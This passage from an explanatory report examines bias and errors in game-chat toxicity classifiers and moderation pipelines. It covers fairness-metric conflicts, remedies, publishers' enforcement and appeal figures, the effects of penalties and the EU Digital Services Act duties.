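Reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves, often to express friendship or pride, are the hardest case. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested general language models, moderation models and Perspective on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. Agreement with the majority judgement of community members ranged from a kappa of −0.10 to 0.30, where zero means agreement no better than chance. For the slur against Black people, nearly every system scored below zero. WildGuard, a moderation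 model, flagged all the reclaimed uses and nearly all the hostile ones. Its developers built it to check conversations with chatbots, so it was a poor fit for the task.

These low scores are partly due to the labels, which *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) collected from 21 members of the three affected communities. Agreement within each community was only 0.06 to 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. When people agree so little, even a very good model cannot closely match their majority vote. The disagreement does not explain WildGuard's errors, because it would have silenced every reclaimed use under any plausible labelling.

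Better text classifiers can solve only part of this problem. The same words can be a greeting between friends or an attack by a stranger, and a publisher usually does not know a player's race or sexual orientation. Recording these facts to decide who may use a slur would create a sensitive database, and players could lie. A publisher can more easily let players choose to see unfiltered chat from friends.

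### Missed abuse of the same groups

A classifier that reacts to group names can also miss abuse that names no group, such as "Go back to the kitchen." When Yang and colleagues reread toxic lines that ToxBuster had missed, a quarter contained implicit racism, ageism or sexism. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues audited five services on ToxiGen, a largely machine-written collection of implied hate and harmless texts. Perspective had the lowest false positive rate, flagging only 1.2% of the harmless texts, but it missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. On longer comments with explicit hate, it missed 21%. Positive words such as "lucky" and "health" made the services more likely to overlook hate.

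A group's name can also directly cause a classifier to miss a toxic message. In the Ubisoft test, the word "yellow" made a toxic label 5.5 points more likely in the reference labels but 2.5 points less likely in ToxBuster's. Players can use the word as an insult to Asian people, and Van Dorpe and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few examples of this.

Wang and Song found that two of their four models missed hateful sentences about women more often than otherwise identical sentences about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. All four models had a balanced accuracy above 95%, so the usual summary score would not have shown the gap. One model classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. It gave similarly contrasting explanations for 22 of the 30 sentence patterns in which it had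 missed hatred of women. These explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answers, but the inconsistent classifications are a fault even if they don't.

There are also gaps for groups other than women. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) compared labels from GPT-5-mini with human labels. The model's F1 score for hate was 0.96 on texts about Christians, but 0.75 on texts about Asian people and 0.76 on texts about Black people. Some of this difference may arise because F1 tends to be higher when more of the texts are hateful.

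### Why the fairness measures conflict

Before correcting such errors, a developer has to decide what equal treatment means. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) uses a definition close to "equality of odds", which requires the same recall and false-positive rate for every group. A developer could also reasonably require equal precision, so that a flag is equally likely to be correct whichever group a line mentions.

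When abuse makes up different shares of the lines about two groups, a classifier generally cannot meet both demands. Suppose that it processes 1,000 lines about each group, with the same recall and false-positive rate for both:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic lines | 500 | 100 |
| Acceptable lines | 500 | 900 |
| Toxic lines flagged (80%) | 400 | 80 |
| Acceptable lines flagged (10%) | 50 | 90 |
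| Precision | 89% | 47% |

Recall, precision and the false-positive rate are linked by a formula:

false-positive rate = recall × (toxic lines ÷ acceptable lines) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

If recall and precision are the same for both groups, the false-positive rate has to differ whenever the ratio of toxic to acceptable lines does. To reach 89% precision for group B at 80% recall, the classifier could wrongly flag only 10 of the 900 acceptable lines, a rate of 1.1% instead of 10%. The developer could instead keep both false-positive rates at 10% and lower group A's precision to 47%, but the classifier would then catch only about 44 of the 500 toxic lines about group A. The conflict would not arise if the classifier were perfect or if both groups had the same share of toxic lines.

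When messages are hidden automatically, the false-positive rate is the better measure to equalise across groups, because it is the chance that a harmless message about a group will be hidden. Precision matters more for penalties because it indicates how likely a flagged player is to be guilty. In the example, a publisher should therefore be slower to punish players over flagged lines about group B, even though the false-positive rate is the same for both groups.

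Borkan and colleagues also propose measures that do not depend on a threshold, so developers can use them to choose a classifier before setting one. One such measure is how often a harmless line about a group scores higher than a toxic line that mentions no group. But all these measures consider only groups mentioned in the text, so a classifier could do well on them and still flag players too often for their dialect.

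### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to add harmless lines with the overrepresented words. In the first example, about 350 more acceptable lines with "gay" would lower the toxic share of lines with that word from 85% to 19%, the share in other lines. According to the Jigsaw slides, the company added 4,620 examples from Wikipedia articles to 127,820 existing ones and assumed that the new ones were not toxic. This saves labelling, but encyclopedia sentences do not resemble game chat. Adding harmless lines also leads to missed abuse, because a classifier that counts single words would miss "ur gay" as an insult once "gay" is no longer evidence of toxicity. A transformer needs chat examples of both harmless and insulting uses to tell them apart.

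Another method, counterfactual augmentation, copies a labelled line and swaps the group, so that "i like being gay" and "i like being straight" both enter the training data as acceptable. Yang and colleagues listed it among the possible remedies for ToxBuster. It takes little effort, but it works only if the label is still correct after the swap. For example, "women belong in the kitchen" repeats a stereotype that disappears when "women" is changed to "men". People therefore have to check the swapped lines, or the method will add wrong labels.

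A publisher that uses a language model can try to correct the error by changing the prompt. Chance and Chang added a statement to the prompt for ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, that reclaimed language did not break the rules. Its F1 score for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But the average score it gave fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for hostile ones, so the model had mostly become more lenient. Adding definitions of reclaimed and hostile use helped some of the other models but made two worse.

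Wang and Song got a similar result with a definition of hate speech that explicitly covered sex. The larger gap for women fell only from 8.3 to 6.7 points, which could be chance. The definition did not mention immigration status, and the same model's gap for immigrants grew from 2.9 to 6.7 points. A publisher that adds a group to its written rules should therefore also test its model on the groups that the rules leave out.

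More varied annotators can reduce bias in the labels. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) found that people's identities and beliefs were strongly associated with how toxic they considered a text. But a few members of a community cannot represent all of it, as the low agreement on reclaimed slurs shows. They also cost more than general annotators. Chance and colleagues paid each of the 21 participants $45, a total of $945 for 300 posts. That is about $3 per post, though each participant answered several questions about every post. At that price, specialist annotators are affordable for lines with identity terms, but not for a whole training set.

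Some systems give a language model past moderation decisions as examples. Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen warn that this can repeat or amplify any bias in those decisions. If moderators once wrongly removed "I'm gay btw", the system could retrieve that decision as an example whenever someone types a similar line.

A publisher can measure the effect of any remedy with about 38 hours of work in total, enough for three people to each read 200 real chat lines for each of the 46 terms at five seconds per line. If half of the lines for a term were acceptable, a measured false-positive rate of 10% could be off by about six points. That is precise enough to identify a classifier that flags most harmless uses of a word. The readers should also label the toxic lines, so that the publisher can tell whether reducing false positives has made the classifier miss more abuse.

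Publishers that use Perspective will soon need such a test, because the service will run only until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It stopped accepting new users in February, and Jigsaw will not help existing users switch to another tool. Replacements can have the same bias. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues point out that Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's data and that Detoxify's documentation warns of bias against vulnerable minorities. They have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts, which developers can still use to compare a new classifier with Perspective. The archive doesn't cover new game chat, so a publisher that wants to make this comparison on its own test lines has to score them with Perspective before the service closes.

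## From a flagged message to a penalty

After a classifier flags a message, the publisher can hide it, penalise the sender or ask a moderator to review it. League of Legends has automatically hidden the worst messages since October 2022. The game hides "zero-tolerance" language from other players and mutes the sender, Sacco reports in *Toxic League of Legends players to be automatically muted in chat* (2022).

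Riot Games lists its penalties in the Community Pact, a code of conduct for all its games. They are warnings, a delay before the next match, temporary loss of features such as chat, temporary suspension, permanent suspension and a hardware ban. A hardware ban blocks the device, so the player can't get around it by opening a new account. Minor offences usually start with a light penalty, but a player can lose their account for a first serious offence. Riot may also apply a penalty to the player's other accounts.

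In March 2026, Riot Games began suspending *League of Legends* players for hate speech, threats and severe aggression in chat (*League of Legends Patch 26.5 Notes*, Cabreros, Haas and Earnest, 2026). Previously, it had only taken away their chat. Riot explained in a */dev* post on the change that players disliked seeing such offenders join new matches immediately.

A chat ban already stops a player from typing more abuse. A game ban may also deter others, but it harms a wrongly flagged player more. Riot justifies the change by citing its confidence in its detection models, but doesn't give an error rate.

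Riot Games says it ran its sabotage detector on live matches for several patches to check for false positives before relying on it. PC Gamer's *League of Legends introduces automated 'player reform' system* reports that when Riot introduced an earlier automatic system for chat, staff planned to check the first few thousand cases. If they checked 3,000 cases and found no mistakes, the error rate would very probably be below 0.1%. The chat system also emailed offenders the messages that had led to their penalty, which gave them something specific to dispute.

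### One message's route at Ubisoft

Ubisoft describes the parts of its moderation system in its transparency report for 2024, though not exactly how they connect. Suppose P4 typed "go back to the kitchen" in a Ubisoft game. This is the likely route:

| Step | Who or what decides | How an error could come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Word filter | Software, using lists that moderators can adjust for each game. The line contains no rude word, so it passes. | Staff read random samples of messages. |
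| Classifier | Software that considers the surrounding conversation. If it flags the line before delivery, nobody else sees it. | Staff read random samples, or P4 contacts customer support. |
| Count | Software that alerts a moderator or imposes a sanction after a set number of reports or offences. | A moderator notices that all the flags come from one misunderstood phrase. |
| Review | A moderator who reads the line in context. | P4 contacts customer support. |
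| Penalty | An internal table that matches penalties to the severity and frequency of offences. | Staff analyse support tickets about wrong detections. |

Of all moderation mistakes, players are least likely to complain about a wrongly hidden message. If the filter hides a player's message sending a teammate to a kitchen on the map, the player will probably rephrase it or give up. A wrongly banned player has a much stronger reason to contact customer support.

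Human review helps most when the moderator has information that the classifier lacked. A moderator who sees only the chat log may not know about the kitchen and could confirm the classifier's mistake.

Ubisoft's counts suggest that many players get no warning before a harsher penalty. Besides the mutes and nearly 20,000 bans for harmful speech already described, it recorded 1,671 automatic blocks of game features but only 437 automatic warnings. A system that began with warnings would normally issue more warnings than bans. However, these counts cover actions that followed reports, so Ubisoft may also send warnings that were not counted.

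### What publishers automate and disclose

Other publishers divide the work differently. Activision's *Player Safety & Positive Play* (2025) covers recent Call of Duty games, and NetEase's *Community Management Upgrade Announcement* (2025) covers the team shooter Marvel Rivals. The figures in Roblox's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) cover all kinds of content in the EU, not just chat.

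| Publisher | What software does | What people do | Information about errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubisoft | Hides text; imposes mutes and a few bans | Decide on nearly all bans for speech | Defines its error rates |
| Riot Games | Blocks the worst messages; penalises reported players | Review appeals | Accepts that some penalties are mistaken |
| Activision | Detects abuse in text, voice and names | Monitor and update the systems | Gives repeat-offence rates, but no error rates |
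| Roblox | Takes 71% of the measures not prompted by a report | Take part in the other 29%; process reports of illegal content | Gives the outcomes of appeals |
| NetEase | Blocks text; screens voice | Decide ambiguous cases | Concedes that it cannot remove all abuse |

These companies disclose more than the last column covers. Riot Games' *Illegal Content* links to separate EU reports, and Activision's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA) Transparency Report 2025* links to spreadsheets for Activision, Blizzard and King.

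Games also differ in whether their moderation systems wait for a player report. Riot Games says its disciplinary system analyses a player's behaviour once someone has reported them. In the smaller game Wildgate, software from GGWP can act without a report, according to Dreamhaven's *Penalties and Appeals in Wildgate*. Systems that wait for reports miss a lot of abuse. Activision (2024) found that only one in five users reported the abuse its voice moderation had detected.

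Roblox took 217,500 measures against harmful speech on its own initiative. Of these, 157,493 removed content, 59,886 suspended an account and 121 closed one. In all 13 of Roblox's categories, the number of cases detected by software alone equals the number of content removals. This suggests that people helped detect every case that led to a suspension or closure, although the match could also result from how Roblox sorted its data.

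The 50 sanctionable players per game per day that Yang and colleagues report for the newer ToxBuster reveal little about its accuracy. The researchers do not give the number of players in each game, how often moderators agreed, or how many penalties Ubisoft later overturned. Consider two invented games that both produce this figure:

| | Players per day | Abusive players | Players identified | Correctly identified | Precision | Recall |
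|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game A | 20,000 | 100 | 50 | 48 | 96% | 48% |
| Game B | 500,000 | 5,000 | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0.6% |

The system works fairly well in game A. In game B, it misses almost every abusive player and wrongly identifies 20 people a day as abusive.

### What overturned penalties show

Roblox received 3.13 million appeals from EU users in 2025:

| Decision appealed | Appeals | Fully reversed | Partly reversed |
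|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of content | 374,241 | 95,266 (25%) | 25,407 (7%) |
| Suspension or closure of an account | 2,755,763 | 295,591 (11%) | 39 |

Roblox therefore reversed about 810 suspensions or closures a day. It may have reversed some of these out of leniency, since it also considers the user's reason for appealing and their behaviour on the platform.

The share of appeals that succeed can differ from the share of penalties that are wrong, because it depends on who appeals. Suppose a publisher imposes 1,000 penalties, of which 50 are mistakes. If 20 of the innocent players and 140 of the guilty ones appeal, and reviewers decide every case correctly, 12.5% of appeals succeed although only 5% of penalties were wrong. If another 240 guilty players appealed, the success rate would fall to 5% without any change in the penalties.

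Roblox's figures also don't show what share of penalised users appealed. The company reports 2.56 million measures taken on its own initiative, which is fewer than the number of appeals because it excludes actions prompted by user reports.

Other companies' reversal rates are hard to compare for the same reasons. Unity reversed 97 of 615 appealed decisions, or 16%. The European Commission reports that online platforms as a whole have reversed 30% of 165 million appealed decisions since the Digital Services Act began to apply.

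Appeals help only if they are quick. Roblox decided the median appeal in under an hour. Users who then went to an independent dispute body waited a median of 43 days. These bodies reversed 26 of the 89 decisions they ruled on, but a player with a three-day suspension would have served it long before the ruling.

Epic Games sends appeals to a human moderator, who can uphold, lift or modify the penalty. A successful appeal can also reveal a mistake that affects other players. When Marvel Rivals' anti-cheat system wrongly banned people using certain compatibility software, NetEase found the cause, listed the affected players and lifted their bans, according to PCGamesN's *Marvel Rivals dev reverses bans and apologizes for cheating accusations*. A publisher could likewise find and lift every chat penalty that resulted from the same misunderstood phrase.

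### Marvel Rivals after the hate speech complaints

In September 2026, a faulty update removed "Hate Speech" from the reasons that Marvel Rivals players could select when reporting someone. Slurs and hate speech then rose greatly, according to PC Gamer's *Marvel Rivals' creative director addresses hate speech controversy* (2026). Reports of hate speech would have fallen during this rise, because players had to choose another category or not report the abuse at all, so the game's reports could not have measured it properly.

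On October 15, NetEase announced that it had increased its penalties for abuse in text and voice chat. *Marvel Rivals Toughens Penalties for Toxic Chat* (DeFelice, 2026) quotes the company's promise of "significantly harsher penalties" for severe or repeated offences. NetEase also published a page explaining its moderation policy and said it would keep improving how it identifies, reviews and penalises abuse. In GamesRadar+'s *Marvel Rivals addresses the game's toxic speech problem* (2026), the company says that such behaviour is not acceptable just because it is common in competitive games.

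Harsher penalties may deter some offenders, but they do not help the system catch more abuse, and they make each false positive more harmful. *Marvel Rivals Has Increased Speech Penalties and Pledges More Moderation* (Kicevski, 2026) cites players who say the game still flags swear words used as compliments. These players want people to review such cases. Kicevski points out that these individual accounts do not show how common the mistakes are.

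NetEase had already said in 2025 that moderators make the final decision in ambiguous cases. But a filter may not classify a message containing a listed swear word as ambiguous, even if a person would immediately recognise it as a compliment. Whether human review helps these players therefore depends on which cases the system sends to moderators.

### Whether penalties change behaviour

Activision says 80% of players who received a warning or temporary restriction for chat did not reoffend, according to Windows Central. Its *Anti-Toxicity / Disruptive Behavior Progress Report* (2024) gives a 67% reduction in repeat voice offenders after the company changed its enforcement in June 2024. Activision also reports that the repeat-offence rate has fallen since December 2024, by more than 43% in Black Ops 6 and by 38% in Warzone.

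None of these figures compares penalised players with similar players who were not penalised, so they cannot show how much the penalties achieved. Suppose every player in a group has a 20% chance of being caught in any month, whatever the publisher does. If the publisher warns everyone it catches in May, 80% of them will not be caught in June, even though the warnings had no effect.

The falling rates are somewhat better evidence, but they have other possible explanations. Banned players cannot reoffend, and some abusive players may have moved to another game. Activision also reports that social media complaints about disruptive play fell by 46% in early 2025, but that could be partly because people posted less about the game as it aged.

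In Modern Warfare II, Li and colleagues found a reduction of up to 70%, but human moderators had reviewed those cases, so the result may not apply to penalties that software imposes alone.

*Community Begins Where Moderation Ends* studies how penalised League of Legends players discuss their punishments on Reddit. It uses criminology to argue that punishment alone does not reform people, and that support from other players could help. The analysis can show how some players understand their penalties, but not whether they later behave better. Players who seek help on a forum may also be more willing to change than other penalised players.

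A randomised trial would give a clearer answer. For mild offences, a publisher could randomly give players either a warning or a one-day chat restriction, then compare their later behaviour. If 20% of the warned players reoffended within a month, about 6,000 players per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 18% among the restricted players. Activision has sent more than 8 million warnings since Black Ops 6 launched, so it could easily run a trial of this size.

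People would need to label some of the later messages, because a player may change their spelling rather than their behaviour. If "n00b" gets past the classifier, a player who switches to it will appear to have reformed. There is little evidence on how often this happens. Yang and colleagues found that the Japanese chat in Ubisoft's games was mostly adversarial, which shows that some players do it, but not how many started because of the filter.

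Instant blocking also lets players test the filter. If each new spelling has a 10% chance of getting through, a player who tries 20 has an 88% chance of finding at least one that works. Hiding messages without telling the sender would make this harder, but would also prevent innocent players from rephrasing or complaining. A publisher could instead examine what players type just after a blocked message and use the new spellings as training examples.

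### How enforcement affects later training

Publishers can use moderation decisions to train the next classifier. Roblox, for example, uses abuse reports this way. The new classifier may then learn the old one's mistakes.

In a million lines, of which 2% are toxic, the classifier from the threshold calculations correctly flags 16,000 and wrongly flags 9,800. If the publisher treats every flag as correct unless the player successfully complains, and players do so for 1% of the wrong flags, 9,702 acceptable lines enter the training data as toxic and make up 38% of all the toxic labels.

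The other 4,000 toxic lines go unflagged. If the publisher labels all unflagged chat acceptable, these lines make up only 0.4% of the acceptable labels. But they may include every example of a coded insult that the classifier has never flagged, in which case retraining on these labels would reinforce the classifier's error.

Penalties also change the chat. Muted players no longer produce examples of abuse, which makes it harder to train a classifier on recent data alone. If penalties cut the share of toxic lines from 2% to 1%, the same classifier's precision would fall from 62% to 45%.

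Players' own filters can add another kind of error. Marvel Rivals lets players choose words they do not want to see, and NetEase regularly considers adding commonly chosen words to the official block list. This could help NetEase find new insults quickly. But if many players muted "gay" or "trans", the official filter might start hiding harmless messages in which players mention their own identity.

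The remedy is to have people read random messages that have not been reported or flagged. Ubisoft already checks random messages, and Roblox has people review some unflagged content for quality. In the example, a sample of 2,500 unflagged lines would take about three and a half hours to read and contain only about ten toxic ones.

A publisher can find more of the missed toxic lines by reading extra lines that score just below the threshold, but it has to weight the results. Suppose 20,000 such lines contain half of the 4,000 missed toxic lines. Reading a random 1,000 would find about 100, each representing 20 toxic lines in the full chat. The publisher still needs a separate random sample of the low-scoring lines, since the classifier may give some toxic lines very low scores.

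Reviewers should also read a random sample of hidden lines, because few players will appeal over a single message. They should label all these lines without knowing the classifier's output.

### Legal duties to explain and hear complaints

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services, which store information for their users, to give reasons when they hide or remove a user's content because it is illegal or breaks their terms. The same applies when they suspend an account or part of the service over such content, which could include a chat restriction. The explanation must cover the facts, the rule or law, any use of automation and the ways to challenge the decision, so "You broke our code of conduct" would not be enough. The duty applies only if the company has the user's electronic contact details.

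Article 20 adds a right to complain, but only for users of online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread users' information to the public. Users have at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform may not decide complaints by automated means alone. Article 21 lets users take the dispute to an independent body.

It is unclear how far these platform duties cover match chat. A message to nine other players is not public in the usual sense, but it is not quite private either, because the sender did not choose the recipients. Riot describes itself as a hosting service and offers EU and UK players an appeal form. Mytona, a mobile publisher, has no formal appeal system, but a person reviews players' requests (*Transparency Report 2025*).

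Companies with fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million are generally exempt from the complaint duties and from annual transparency reports, but they must still give reasons if they are hosting services. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU can be designated as "very large" and face extra duties. Roblox does not have this status, so it reports once a year instead of twice, according to Maynard in *Roblox's EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report (2025) Is Live*.

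The Act protects users in the EU even if the publisher is based elsewhere. Players outside the EU have to rely on their own country's laws or on the publisher's appeal policy.
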